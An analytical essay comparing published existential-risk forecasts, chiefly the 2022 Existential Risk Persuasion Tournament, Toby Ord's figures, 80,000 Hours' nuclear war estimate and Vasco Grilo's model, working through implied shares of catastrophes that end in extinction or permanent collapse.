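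The two sources agree only about AI, where both imply a share of 100%. This agreement is weak confirmation because the 2015 report cites the 2008 survey as a source for its AI figure, and Sandberg and Bostrom both helped with the 2015 project. Aird (2020), who compiled a database of existential risk estimates, warns that many estimators had probably seen one another's numbers.

Copying can also introduce mistakes. Aird lists the 2015 infinite impact figure for synthetic biology as 0.0001%, a hundredth of the published 0.01%, and gives the period for the climate figure as 100 years instead of 200. Dividing the miscopied synthetic biology figure by the published threshold figure would give a permanent share of 0.01% instead of 1%.

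## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a much more laborious version of the 2008 Oxford survey. The institute asked 169 people for the chance of a catastrophe and the chance of extinction from each of several hazards, let them debate their answers from June to October, and offered prizes for good forecasts.

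### Four months of argument

The participants included 89 superforecasters, generalists with an unusually good record of predicting events up to about two years away. The other 80 were experts in fields such as AI, nuclear weapons and biosecurity, typically from universities, research laboratories or think tanks.

Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, describes the tournament's four stages. Participants first forecast alone. They then joined online groups made up of either superforecasters or experts, and could revise their forecasts after discussion. Next, the organisers merged each superforecaster group with an expert group for another round of debate and revision. Finally, the groups read one another's forecasts and arguments and made their last changes. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament.

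Forecasts for 2100 are hard to score because nobody will know for decades whether they were accurate. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) had given this slow feedback as a reason why forecasting tournaments suit existential risk badly. The organisers promised prizes for accuracy on questions that resolve by 2024 and 2030. For later dates they used reciprocal scoring, in which forecasters also predict what the other superforecasters and the experts will say, and are scored on the accuracy of those predictions. Someone who has understood both sides should be able to predict both. But the method rewards knowledge of other people's opinions, so it can't detect a mistake that everyone shares.

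In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, one of the organisers explains that the tournament asked about two levels of severity. A hazard causes a catastrophe if it kills more than 10% of living people within five years, and extinction if fewer than 5,000 people remain. Famine deaths after a nuclear war count as nuclear deaths. The five-year window mostly excludes climate change, which kills slowly. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives no climate figure in a table of the main risks.

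### Nuclear war leads on catastrophe, AI on extinction

These are the superforecasters' median forecasts for 2100. The last column divides the extinction figure by the catastrophe figure.

| Hazard | More than 10% dead | Extinction | Implied extinction share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 0.074% | 2% |
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% | 18% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 0.01% | 1% |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.0018% | 0.2% |
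| All pathogens | 1.8% | 0.012% | 0.7% |
| Asteroids, volcanoes and similar | 0.05% | 0.0043% | 9% |
| All causes | 9.05% | 1% | 11% |

The superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were almost twice as likely as AI to kill at least a tenth of humanity, but that AI was five times as likely as nuclear weapons to kill everyone. The order reverses because their forecasts imply that a catastrophe killing at least a tenth of humanity is nearly ten times as likely to end in extinction if AI causes it.

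Their spending preferences split in a similar way. When the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000, or 100 new researchers, among the risks, both superforecasters and experts gave AI the largest share. The superforecasters put nuclear weapons first only in the survey after the tournament, and only when they imagined dividing $50 billion in a world that spent nothing on these risks.

The written arguments help explain why the nuclear share is so low. Forecasters expected a war between great powers to strike mostly the Northern Hemisphere, and thought people in the Arctic tundra or on remote Pacific islands would probably survive. Some thought a war between India and Pakistan could cause a catastrophic nuclear winter, while others doubted that even a global war would. Sceptics about AI risk also pointed to people in remote places, and said an AI would have little reason to make the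 great effort needed to hunt them down. Others replied that an AI might use up resources people need, or change the environment for its own purposes, for example by cooling the planet. Living somewhere remote would protect people less from these dangers than from a war, because a war ends.

The experts gave higher figures in almost every case. Each median below comes from specialists in that hazard, except in the last row, which covers all the experts.

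| Hazard | More than 10% dead | Extinction | Implied extinction share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 8% | 0.55% | 7% |
| AI | 12% | 3% | 25% |
| Engineered pathogens | 4% | 1% | 25% |
| Natural pathogens | 1.5% | 0.01% | 0.7% |
| All causes | 20% | 6% | 30% |

For the experts, AI leads at both levels, so the reversal between nuclear war and AI appears only among the superforecasters.

The nuclear specialists put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe at twice the superforecasters' estimate, but the chance of extinction at more than seven times theirs. The Forecasting Research Institute suggests that the two groups may disagree more about how bad the nuclear winter would be than about whether a nuclear war will happen. Experts in other fields also gave an 8% chance of a nuclear catastrophe, but only a 0.19% chance of extinction, which is about 2% of the catastrophe figure. The nuclear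 specialists were therefore more pessimistic about extinction than the other experts, which does not fit well with Ord's impression that the people who study nuclear winter doubt it could kill everyone. However, there were only 13 nuclear specialists, and they may not have been experts on nuclear winter.

### How the share changes with the threshold and the date

The forecasts on engineered pathogens show how the extinction share depends on what counts as a catastrophe. The organisers also asked for the chance that an engineered pathogen kills more than 1% of people by 2100. According to Clancy, the median superforecaster said 4% and the median expert 10.25%. Extinction makes up 0.25% of that risk for superforecasters and 10% for experts. If only pandemics that kill more than 10% of people count, the share is about 1% for superforecasters and 25% for experts.

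The date matters too, and more than one might expect.

| Implied extinction share | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, superforecasters | 0.2% | 0.5% | 2% |
| Nuclear weapons, experts | 2% | 4% | 7% |
| AI, superforecasters | 1% | 4% | 18% |
| AI, experts | 6% | 22% | 25% |

The rise for AI makes sense, because a forecaster who expects AI to grow more capable should expect later disasters to be harder to survive. The ninefold rise in the superforecasters' nuclear share is harder to explain. Delay may account for some of it, since a war in 2029 could take years to kill the last survivors. The superforecasters did not seem to share Ord's worry about a new arms race, which would have been a good reason for the rise. They expected the number of warheads to grow only about 6%, from 12,700 in 2024 to 13,500 in 2040. The most likely explanation is that people find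 it hard to tell very small probabilities apart. The medians for nuclear extinction by 2030 and 2050 are 0.001% and 0.01%, which look like round numbers for "hardly any chance". Someone who multiplied the 2% from the last column by a chance of nuclear war this decade would get an extinction risk about ten times higher than the superforecasters' own estimate.

### Ratios of medians

These shares are ratios of medians, like those from the Oxford survey, so the typical superforecaster may not have believed that 18% of AI catastrophes end in extinction. The medians for separate hazards also don't add up to the medians for all causes. The superforecasters' extinction medians sum to about 0.47%, but their median for extinction from any cause was 1%. Their catastrophe medians sum to 8%, much closer to their all-cause median of 9.05%. The overall extinction share is therefore 11% using the all-cause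 medians and 6% using the sums. The experts' catastrophe figures sum to 25.5% even without asteroids or volcanoes, which is more than the 20% total given by the experts as a whole. This is what one would expect if specialists worry most about their own subject.

The organisers used a single survey after the tournament to collect forecasts for pathogens that kill a tenth of humanity or everyone, because their funders worried that discussing the subject would spread dangerous information. Although nobody debated these questions directly, the superforecasters' median for extinction by engineered pathogen fell from 0.1% before the tournament to 0.01% after it, while their median for a catastrophe fell only from 1.3% to 0.85%. The implied share of catastrophes that end in extinction fell from 8% to about 1%. The experts' extinction figure stayed at 1% over the same period.

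Question wording can matter even more. In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, a reader noted that members of the public gave estimates six orders of magnitude lower when the institute asked for odds instead of percentages. An employee of the institute, speaking personally, replied that the effect on experts and superforecasters was probably smaller, because the experts mostly had settled views already and superforecasters are used to probabilities. The reader answered that an effect smaller than a factor of a million could still be large. Such a bias would distort an extinction forecast of 0.01% far more than a catastrophe forecast of 4%, and so would distort their ratio.

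### The missing question

No question in the tournament covered whether survivors would rebuild, so the forecasts give e but not n, and existential risk as Ord defines it cannot be calculated from them alone. For the superforecasters, total existential risk this century could be anywhere between 1% (if n is zero, so only extinction counts) and 9.05% (if n is 100%, so every catastrophe is permanent). In their forecasts, nuclear war becomes a larger existential risk than AI once n passes about 14%. For the experts, the total could be between 6% and 20%.

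Clancy, a research fellow at Open Philanthropy, ran into this gap while studying whether faster science is worth the added danger of engineered pandemics. Clancy's model uses the yearly chance that the world carries on much as it does now, so that past trends remain a guide to the future. Those trends would be broken by extinction, by AI that made the economy grow explosively (which Clancy takes to mean by more than 15% in a year), or by a disaster that left people alive but sent them "back to the stone age". The tournament has no forecast for the last of these, so Clancy computed the yearly chance twice, once with the extinction forecasts and once with the catastrophe forecasts. Both versions leave out engineered pandemics, which the model treats separately.

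| By 2100, unless stated | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction from other causes | 0.9% | 5.1% |
| Catastrophe from other causes | 8.3% | 16.7% |
| Explosive economic growth | 2.75% | 25% |
| Yearly chance that the world carries on, using extinction | 99.95% | 99.54% |
| Yearly chance that the world carries on, using catastrophe | 99.85% | 99.3% |

The truth should lie between the two versions, and nearer the extinction one if Clancy is right to suspect that losing 10% of the population would not be enough to change humanity's course permanently. For the superforecasters, the yearly chance that the world changes beyond recognition is 0.05% in the extinction version and 0.15% in the catastrophe version. Clancy used the extinction version to adjust the forecasts of engineered pandemics. The adjustment was needed because the model requires the chance of a pandemic in a world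 that carries on, and in some of the futures that the forecasters had in mind, the world ends or changes completely first. It raised the experts' chance of a pandemic that kills more than 1% of people from 10.25% to 14.62%, and the superforecasters' from 4% to 4.16%. Clancy judged all four estimates of the yearly chance that the world carries on to be too high and used 98% in the main model, mostly because of other people's forecasts of when transformative AI will arrive.

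The missing number matters more in another part of the same paper. Clancy estimates how valuable the distant future would have to be to justify delaying science by a year to postpone new biological weapons. The model needs the yearly chance that such weapons end civilization for good. Clancy says this includes a collapse without extinction, but then uses only the extinction forecasts. On the superforecasters' figures, new technology would add about 0.00016 percentage points to the yearly chance of extinction, and about 0.0064 points to the yearly chance of a pandemic that kills more than a tenth of people but not everyone. If civilization never recovered from just one in 40 of those pandemics, the risk of it ending for good would double. At one in ten, the risk would be five times as high, and the future would have to be worth only about 3,800 years of the present world's wellbeing to justify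 the delay, rather than the 19,000 years Clancy calculates in the more realistic version of the model.

The Forecasting Research Institute did include collapse in a follow-up study on AI in April and May 2023. The study brought together 11 people who were very worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters, and asked them for the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100. The definition covered extinction, and also a world whose economy stays below $1 trillion a year (in 2022 dollars) or whose population stays below a million, in either case for at least a million years. An economy of a billion people would fall below $1 trillion only if average income were under $1,000 a year, so a permanent return to poor farming would often count. After eight weeks, the median estimate was 20% in the worried group and 0.12% among the sceptics.

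Although the definition includes unrecoverable collapse, the study does not give n, because each person gave one probability for extinction and collapse together, with no separate figure for catastrophes that humanity recovers from. One thing the groups disagreed about was whether killing every living person would remain difficult for an advanced AI, which is a dispute about e. Both groups put the chance that powerful AI would arrive by 2100 at about 90%. When the forecasts covered the next thousand years and included outcomes such as a halving of the population or widespread misery, the sceptics' median was 30% and the worried group's was 40%.

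### Engineered pandemics

Different views of recovery can explain a lot of disagreement about existential risk, but not all of it. Ord puts the existential risk from engineered pandemics at one in 30, or 3.3%, by 2120. The superforecasters put the chance that an engineered pathogen would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 0.8%. Since f can't exceed 100%, their forecast implies an existential risk of at most 0.8%. Extending the forecast to 2120 at the same yearly rate raises the limit to about 1%, still less than a third of Ord's figure.

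Lowering the threshold for a catastrophe does little to reconcile the two estimates. If milder pandemics could also ruin humanity's prospects, the relevant number would be the superforecasters' 4% chance of an engineered pandemic that kills more than 1% of people. Matching Ord's total would then require humanity to fail to recover from five out of six such pandemics, which hardly anyone could believe. So Ord and the superforecasters must disagree about c, the chance of a catastrophe. If Ord thinks humanity would never recover from half of all such catastrophes, he puts the chance of one at 6.7%, about eight times their figure. If he thinks it would never recover from a tenth of them, he puts the chance at 33%.

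The experts' estimates are barely compatible with Ord's figure. They gave a 4% chance of a catastrophe and a 1% chance of extinction, so to match his figure, 78% of the populations that survived a catastrophe would have to fail to recover.

On nuclear war, by contrast, Ord and the superforecasters give similar numbers, but for different outcomes. Ord puts the chance of full-scale war at 5% and the permanent share at 2%, while the superforecasters put the chance of catastrophe at 4% and the extinction share at just under 2%. Ord's 2% is also meant to cover collapse without recovery. Someone who accepted both Ord's share and the superforecasters' e would therefore have to be about 99.8% sure that the survivors of a nuclear war would rebuild, which is close to the most optimistic opinion Ord has reported.

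Ord's 10% estimate for AI is also higher than the superforecasters' 2.13% chance of an AI catastrophe. This comparison is less clear-cut, because Ord would count an AI takeover that killed less than a tenth of humanity.

Ord and the superforecasters also rank the hazards differently. Ord puts the existential risk from engineered pandemics at about 33 times that from nuclear war, while the superforecasters consider extinction by nuclear war seven times as likely as extinction by an engineered pathogen. Readers of the institute's announcement found this surprising. One who had read the forecasters' reasons for their nuclear figure thought they had considered the right things but still settled on too high a number.

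### How far to trust forecasts from 2022

Participants stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the figures reflect what they believed then. The two groups disagreed sharply, and Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither persuaded the other much in four months of discussion, although participants had incentives to share their best arguments.

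Clancy thought there was about a three in four chance that the superforecasters were closer to the truth than the experts, partly because the people who best predicted others' answers gave lower risks. The fifth of superforecasters who were best at this put the risk of extinction from all causes at 0.4%, and the worst fifth put it at 7%. On AI, Hadshar's figures suggest that the best fifth differed from superforecasters as a whole mainly about e. They gave AI a 1.82% chance of causing a catastrophe, not far below the 2.13% for all superforecasters, but only a 0.088% chance of causing extinction. These figures imply an e of 5%, compared with 18% for all superforecasters.

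Clancy also noticed that participants who worried more about AI worried more about unrelated risks. The third of participants most worried about AI gave a 0.14% chance of a catastrophe from causes such as asteroids and volcanoes, while the least worried third gave 0.01%. Knowing more about AI should not change anyone's view of asteroids, and Clancy suspects that gloomy people are more likely to become experts on catastrophe. The comments on the institute's announcement add some support. About 42% of the experts had been to a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where existential risk is a common topic, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Before the end, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, so the experts who stayed may have been unusually open to strange ideas.

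Hadshar is more cautious about the scoring evidence. Both groups predicted the experts' forecasts equally well. Superforecasters did better overall because they were better at predicting the forecasts of other superforecasters, a fairly small group who have spent a lot of time talking to one another about forecasts.

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) found that superforecasters and experts had been about equally accurate overall. Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance and experts an 8.6% chance that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical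 Olympiad by July 2025, when one did. Across that question and three AI benchmarks, superforecasters assigned an average probability of 9.7% to the actual outcomes, and experts 24.6%. Both groups overestimated progress in green technology.

People who did well on these short-run questions were neither more nor less worried about the long run, so the results do not settle which group to believe about extinction. They do strengthen the case for using median forecasts, which were considerably more accurate than the typical individual's. Individual forecasters, however, did no better than a rule that assumed nothing would change, partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen.

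None of the resolved questions tests an extinction share. The AI results are mostly evidence about how soon powerful systems will arrive, which affects c. They might also affect e indirectly, because the superforecasters' extinction share for AI rises from 4% by 2050 to 18% by 2100. If the capabilities the superforecasters expected late in the century arrive decades earlier, the 18% may be a better guide to the 2050s than the 4%.

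In a survey after the tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that by 2070 there is cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, or AI that transforms the economy about as profoundly, and then to give the chance of human extinction by 2100. The median was 1% for superforecasters and 6% for AI experts. Their earlier medians for extinction from AI were 0.225% and 2%. The apparent increase is an uncertain basis for updating the forecasts, because the new question covered extinction from any cause. The medians for extinction from all causes, with no assumption about AI, had already been 1% and 6%, so some or all of the increase could come from the wider question.

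More recent forecasts cover the catastrophe better than its aftermath. In the institute's 2026 survey, AI experts gave nearly the same event a median probability of 10% with rapid progress and 2% with slow progress. Multiplying these by the 2022 experts' 25% extinction share gives a 2.5% and a 0.5% chance of extinction, respectively. This combination is fairer than most because the thresholds match, but the 25% reflects opinion from four years earlier and covers only extinction.

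## The 80,000 Hours nuclear war estimate

80,000 Hours, a charity that advises people on how to do good with their careers, puts the existential risk from nuclear war at about 0.01%, a tenth of Ord's figure. *Nuclear weapons*, Benjamin Hilton's June 2024 profile for 80,000 Hours, puts the chance of a nuclear war in the next hundred years at 20–50% and the chance that one kills more than a tenth of the world's people by 2100 at about 10%, so the gap does not come from expecting fewer wars.

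### One war in a thousand

Dividing 0.01% by 10% gives an f of 0.1%, so a nuclear war that kills a tenth of the world's population would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of destroying humanity's prospects. The two figures cover slightly different periods, but extending the 10% to a full century at the same yearly rate only lowers f to 0.08%. Defining the event as any nuclear war changes f more, lowering it to between 0.02% and 0.05%, because the 20–50% probability of such a war includes wars fought with a handful of weapons.

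Ord's 2% is the share for a full-scale war, which he thinks has a 5% chance of happening. Wars that kill a tenth of humanity are a broader group. If that group includes all of Ord's full-scale wars, and no other war in it does permanent damage, his figures imply an f of 1% for the group. Ord's share would then be ten times that of 80,000 Hours at the same threshold, not twenty times.

The 10% is itself higher than the forecasts in the 2022 tournament, where superforecasters gave such a war a 4% chance and nuclear specialists gave it 8%. 80,000 Hours regards the tournament as the most informative source on extinction from nuclear war, but sides with the participants who were more sceptical about nuclear winter. It is much more optimistic than the superforecasters about what would follow a war. The superforecasters' median forecast for extinction alone was 0.074%, seven times the 80,000 Hours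 figure for every kind of existential catastrophe.

### Why the share is so low

An 800-kiloton warhead, a common size on Russian missiles, would kill nearly everyone within about 2.5 km, an area of 20 square kilometres. Towns and cities cover roughly 3.5 million square kilometres, so 80,000 Hours calculates that destroying them all would take about 175,000 of these warheads. The world has about 12,000 nuclear warheads of all sizes. Very small bombs would waste less energy, but the job would still take 52 million of them, perfectly aimed, with slightly more total explosive power than the world's arsenals held at their peak. These figures also leave out the 45% of people who live outside urban areas.

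This is a good argument against extinction by blast, but it has little bearing on recovery. If the war destroyed enough refineries, ports and power stations, industry could fail worldwide even with most towns still standing.

Nuclear winter is the more plausible route to extinction, but models of it give different results. For a war in which India and Pakistan explode 100 bombs of 15 kilotons each, the climate scientists Alan Robock and Brian Toon find 1–2°C of cooling, lasting three to ten years. A team at Los Alamos National Laboratory finds 0–0.5°C, mostly near the poles. 80,000 Hours expects the actual cooling to fall between these estimates. Some famine studies suggest that about 4°C of cooling would kill around eight billion people, nearly everyone. But 80,000 Hours considers these studies highly uncertain, and in most models people in much of the southern hemisphere survive even a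 very large war.

The most specific estimate comes from Luke Oman, who worked with Robock on a 2007 model of nuclear winter. In 2012 Oman put the chance that nobody would survive if a war sent 150 million tonnes of soot into the atmosphere, the worst case in that model, at between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000. Two colleagues he consulted gave no numbers but thought the chance very low or close to zero.

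Oman reasoned from the eruption of the Toba volcano about 70,000 years ago, which our ancestors survived and which may have cooled the climate about as much as a nuclear war would. Oman expected survivors to live by fishing and by farming with little fuel or fertiliser, mainly in places such as New Zealand, and thought that between 1,000 and 5,000 people would be enough to keep the species going. Later papers weakened the comparison by suggesting that Toba cooled the climate less than Oman had assumed. Oman said that if a smaller shock nearly wiped out humanity then, the chance of extinction after a nuclear war would be significantly higher. Oman had never made an estimate like this before and acknowledged that it could be wrong.

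Oman estimated e at 0.001–0.01% for one severe scenario. Even if every war that killed a tenth of humanity produced as much soot as that scenario, a 10% chance of such a war would give an extinction risk of between one in a million and one in 100,000. The 80,000 Hours total is ten to a hundred times higher. Part of the difference is a reasonable allowance for larger arsenals. Metaculus forecasters gave about a 10% chance that the world will have more than 500,000 warheads by 2075, though only 19 people had answered. Tension between states makes both arms build-ups and wars more likely, so a nuclear war this century is fairly likely to follow a build-up. Oman thought that a hundredfold increase in warheads would raise the danger less than a hundredfold, because there are only so many cities to burn. How badly the war affected the southern hemisphere would matter more.

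The 2015 Global Challenges Foundation report also implies a permanent share of 0.1% for nuclear war. This match is weak support for the figure, because the report drew on the same interview with Oman and 80,000 Hours had already seen the report's estimate.

### The missing recovery estimate

80,000 Hours considers three ways a nuclear war could become an existential catastrophe: the explosions kill everyone, nuclear winter kills everyone, or the war's knock-on effects lead to a catastrophe later. It doesn't separately estimate the probability that civilization collapses and never recovers. It guesses that a refuge in the southern hemisphere would keep much of today's technology, which amounts to assuming that a worldwide collapse is very unlikely.

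New Zealand is the usual example of such a refuge, and 80,000 Hours cites a paper finding that it could probably feed itself through a nuclear winter. A reader of the profile replied that New Zealand imports all its refined fuel, and that without diesel, imported fertiliser and farm chemicals, harvests would be much smaller and food would be hard to move. The reader agreed that the existential risk was very low, and thought that a fairly small local supply of biofuel could prevent a famine. In another discussion of nuclear extinction, a commenter worried that refugees might overwhelm the country.

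Ord's 2% does include an explicit assumption about recovery, which he stated only in 2024, in an online comment. For nuclear war and several other hazards, his working assumption was that extinction and unrecoverable collapse contributed about equally to the risk. He took collapse to be about ten times as likely as direct extinction, but with a 90% chance of recovery (n = 10%). To get 2%, about 1% of full-scale wars must kill everyone and about 10% must cause a collapse.

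This makes it possible to vary n in both estimates. The middle column of the table uses Ord's figures. The right-hand column uses the 10% chance of catastrophe from 80,000 Hours, with half of its 0.1% share assumed to be extinction. 80,000 Hours gives no figure for the chance of collapse, so the column uses Ord's 10%.

| Non-recovery probability n | 5% chance of war, 1% of wars kill everyone | 10% chance of war, 0.05% of wars kill everyone |
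|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 0.006% |
| 0.5% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| 10% | 0.10% | 0.11% |
| 50% | 0.30% | 0.51% |
| 90% | 0.50% | 0.91% |

The published 80,000 Hours total corresponds to an n of 0.5%, and Ord's to 10%. If both used 10%, the totals would nearly agree, because 80,000 Hours' higher chance of war would offset its lower chance of extinction. The borrowed 10% chance of collapse may be too high for the right-hand column, since a war that kills a tenth of humanity is on average less destructive than a full-scale one. With a 5% chance of collapse and an n of 10%, the total would be 0.055%, still more than five times the published figure. Someone who accepts 0.01% therefore has to be very confident either that civilization would survive the war somewhere or that it would recover.

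### How the estimate fell

80,000 Hours published its first profile of nuclear war in April 2016 and announced it in *Why and how to work on nuclear security* (2016). In the abstract of an older version, Benjamin Todd described an unknown risk of extinction through nuclear winter and "a social collapse from which we never recover". 80,000 Hours had added estimates to the profile by May 2024, putting the direct existential risk below 0.01% and the indirect risk around ten times higher, so the total could have been as high as 0.11%.

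In the June 2024 version, the total risk is 0.01%, and indirect effects are no more likely than direct ones to cause an existential catastrophe. The indirect risk is therefore at most about 0.005%, down from as much as 0.1%. The direct risk must be at least 0.005%, which is compatible with its old limit, so nearly all of the fall in the total came from the change of view about indirect effects.

The new reasoning is that a war could raise or lower the later risk. Survivors might be more vulnerable to a pandemic, or warlords might get hold of powerful weapons. But people might also become more careful, and slower technological progress might make new dangers easier to handle. 80,000 Hours says there is very little evidence and calls the overall effect unclear. A month earlier, in *New career review* (2024), Hilton had warned that a pandemic during a nuclear winter might end humanity.

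Vasco Grilo, the commenter who disputed Ord's nuclear figure after the 2024 talk, replied to the career review that the direct risk was astronomically low, and that ten times that risk was too. Hilton answered that he was working on a longer article and found Grilo's work helpful. Grilo's multiplication is a mistake, though, because the factor of ten compared two separate guesses. Lowering one does not lower the other, since a war could change who runs the world even if its soot could not kill everyone.

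### Grilo's one in 170 billion

80,000 Hours lists Grilo's own estimate in a table beside the others. Grilo puts the risk of extinction from nuclear war at 5.93 × 10⁻¹² a year, or about one in 170 billion. Over a century, that is less than one in a billion.

Grilo combined two estimates. One comes from the death tolls of past wars, to which Grilo fitted 111 statistical models, and is 6.36 × 10⁻¹⁴ a year. The other follows a nuclear war step by step:

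- a 1.31% chance each year that someone detonates a nuclear weapon in war, from a Metaculus forecast
- a 4.22% chance that the world then can't grow enough food, from a simulation of how many weapons would hit cities and how much soot they would produce
- a one-in-a-million chance that the food shortage leads to extinction

Grilo took the geometric mean of the two estimates, which is the square root of their product (5.53 × 10⁻¹⁰), or about 0.00235%. An ordinary average would have been 47 times higher, at about 0.11%.

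Grilo's estimate of c is surprisingly close to Ord's. A 1.31% annual chance of a detonation, and a 4.22% chance that a detonation leads to a global food shortage, give about a 5% chance of such a shortage this century, the same as Ord's chance of a full-scale war. The disagreement is almost all about e, where Grilo's one in a million is 10 to 100 times lower than Oman's range for a war with more soot.

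Grilo based the one-in-a-million figure on the typical lifespan of a mammal species, about a million years. One critic objected that species last this long in ordinary conditions, not during a worldwide famine, and that the same reasoning would make extinction no more likely with a nuclear war than without one. Grilo replied that humans are normally much safer than other mammals, and that a severe food shortage would raise their extinction risk to that of a typical species. This answers the charge of inconsistency, but gives no reason to think the risk would be one in a million rather than one in a thousand.

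Grilo answered the charge of overconfidence by saying that if the superforecasters were right, the model would have to be missing 99.9998% of the risk, which would be surprising. Another critic disagreed, arguing that when a model gives a very low risk, most of the real risk comes from the possibility that the model is wrong. For example, if a program that should print random digits prints 200 zeros in a row, the modelled chance of that is 10⁻²⁰⁰, but the chance of a bug is far greater. This seems right, but it does not establish how large the allowance for error should be.

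Grilo also thinks a worldwide collapse is very unlikely, partly because a Russian first strike could destroy an area only about 70% the size of Portugal. Even if a collapse eventually ended in extinction, Grilo expects a full recovery, meaning that another species as capable as humans would evolve. If this takes 132 million years on average and the Earth stays habitable for another billion years, the chance that it never happens is about 0.05%.

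That is a much broader idea of recovery than anyone else in this debate uses. It fits Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe, which refers to intelligent life from Earth, but most estimators count human extinction as permanent. The 132 million years is also an assumption. Grilo doubles the 66 million years since the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs to allow for further extinctions. Human-level intelligence has evolved only once, so nobody knows whether 66 million years was typical or unusually short.

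### Recovery with different values

A nuclear war could do lasting damage even if civilization always recovered. William MacAskill, a philosopher who co-founded 80,000 Hours, thought it quite plausible that "the biggest deal when it comes to a nuclear war" for the very long-term future would be its effect on the values of the civilization that returns, not the chance of extinction. He had in mind whether liberal democracies or a dictatorship would go on to develop artificial general intelligence (AI that can do whatever human minds can).

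The critic who thinks most of the existential risk from nuclear weapons is indirect described how this might happen. In this scenario, a war between Russia and NATO wrecks the Western economies and their supply of computer chips, leaving China dominating the world just as very powerful AI arrives. Whoever controls that AI could make a dictatorship permanent. The argument doesn't depend on an extreme nuclear winter. The critic also thought an all-out war would make it far more likely that some state would release a hidden arsenal of biological weapons, and Grilo asked for evidence of that.

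This kind of harm falls outside n and needs another term, the chance of a catastrophic war times the amount by which the war raises the chance of a permanently bad regime. If the chance of war is 10%, a one-percentage-point rise in the chance of such a regime adds 0.1%, ten times the whole 80,000 Hours estimate. The rise has to be below 0.05 percentage points to stay within the 0.005% that 80,000 Hours can allow for indirect effects.

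80,000 Hours considers this argument. It thinks the world is better off with more liberal democratic influence, but it finds it very hard to predict how a war would change people's values, and it thinks permanent lock-in is very unlikely even with transformative AI. If a war were as likely to improve values as to worsen them, the effects would cancel on average. But they need to cancel almost exactly for the total to stay so low.

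The result also depends on when powerful AI arrives. Suppose that a catastrophic war raises the chance of permanent dictatorship by five percentage points, but only if it happens before powerful AI arrives. If AI arrives in seven years, the chance of such a war first is about 1% at the 80,000 Hours rate, which adds 0.05 percentage points to the chance of dictatorship. If AI arrives in 2060, the chance of a war first is nearly 5%, which adds about 0.23 points. Early AI leaves less time for a war to happen first, but AI might also make war more likely. A reader of the profile was surprised that it mentioned AI so little, and guessed that dangers linked to AI might account for most of the nuclear risk over the next 30 years.

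Grilo accepted that these effects could matter and that research on them would be valuable, but doubted that they were large. Grilo argued that a war might not favour China, since the United States might attack China to keep its own position, and that most of the risk of permanent totalitarianism probably involves no catastrophe. Grilo would not be surprised if the chance that a nuclear war leads to AI lock-in this century were below one in 100 million. Given Grilo's 5% chance of a global food shortage from nuclear war, that would mean a war causing such a shortage raises the chance of lock-in by less than one in five million. Such a low figure is hard to justify on a subject that Grilo says people have barely studied.

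Grilo argues more convincingly that anyone who worries mainly about which values shape advanced AI can probably do more by working on AI directly, and that it would be a suspicious coincidence if preventing nuclear war were the best way to influence those values. The long-term harm of a war could still be large. The critic who described the Chinese scenario had already favoured spending less than 1% as much on nuclear risk as on AI.

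## Resilient foods compared with AI safety research

The 80,000 Hours figures imply that about one catastrophic nuclear war in 1,000 would permanently ruin humanity's prospects. Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues (2022) assume much larger losses in *Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes*. On average, a full-scale nuclear war destroys 42% of humanity's long-term potential in one version of their model and 7% in the other. They conclude with 84–99% confidence that, for a donor who cares about the distant future, food research is more cost-effective than AI safety research.

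Resilient foods, such as mushrooms, sugar made from plant fibre, bacteria that feed on natural gas, and seaweed, need little or no sunlight. Simple greenhouses in the tropics might also work. The world stores only about half a year's food, and by one estimate about 90% of the people who survived the bombs in a nuclear war would starve if smoke blocked the sun for five years. Storing enough food for everyone would be very expensive, so one proposal is to spend roughly $100 million on research, pilot plants and government plans. Most of the benefit comes from making worldwide collapse, and the need to rebuild after it, less likely.

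### How the model works

Most of the inputs are very uncertain, so Denkenberger and colleagues used a Monte Carlo model. They gave each input a range of possible values. In each of 32,000 runs, the model drew one value from each range and calculated how much good a dollar does when spent on food research and on AI safety research. Their "confidence" is the share of runs in which food research does more good per dollar. If all the ranges are in the wrong place, a high confidence can mean very little.

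The two versions have the same structure but different inputs. For the survey version, the authors sent questions to 32 researchers who study global catastrophes, and eight replied. Each run picks one of those replies at random. Denkenberger supplied most of the other inputs. Anders Sandberg, who also ran the 2008 Oxford survey, chose the inputs for the other version.

The survey asked how much a war between the United States and Russia, with thousands of weapons, would reduce humanity's potential. The answers ranged from 1% at the 5th percentile to 90% at the 95th, against 5–10% in Sandberg's version. With eight replies, these percentiles are close to the lowest and highest answers, so one professional risk researcher apparently said about 1% and another about 90%. The paper cites an older 80,000 Hours profile, which put the loss at 30%, in support of the survey's 42% average. The charity's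 2024 figures imply a loss about 300 times smaller.

### Following a dollar through the model

Multiplying the average inputs gives a rough version of the calculation for nuclear war.

| Input (average) | Survey version | Sandberg's version |
|---|---|---|
| Chance per year of full-scale war | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| Potential lost if it happens | 42% | 7% |
| Share of that loss the food programme averts | 30% | 20% |
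| Years the preparation stays useful | 20 | 75 |
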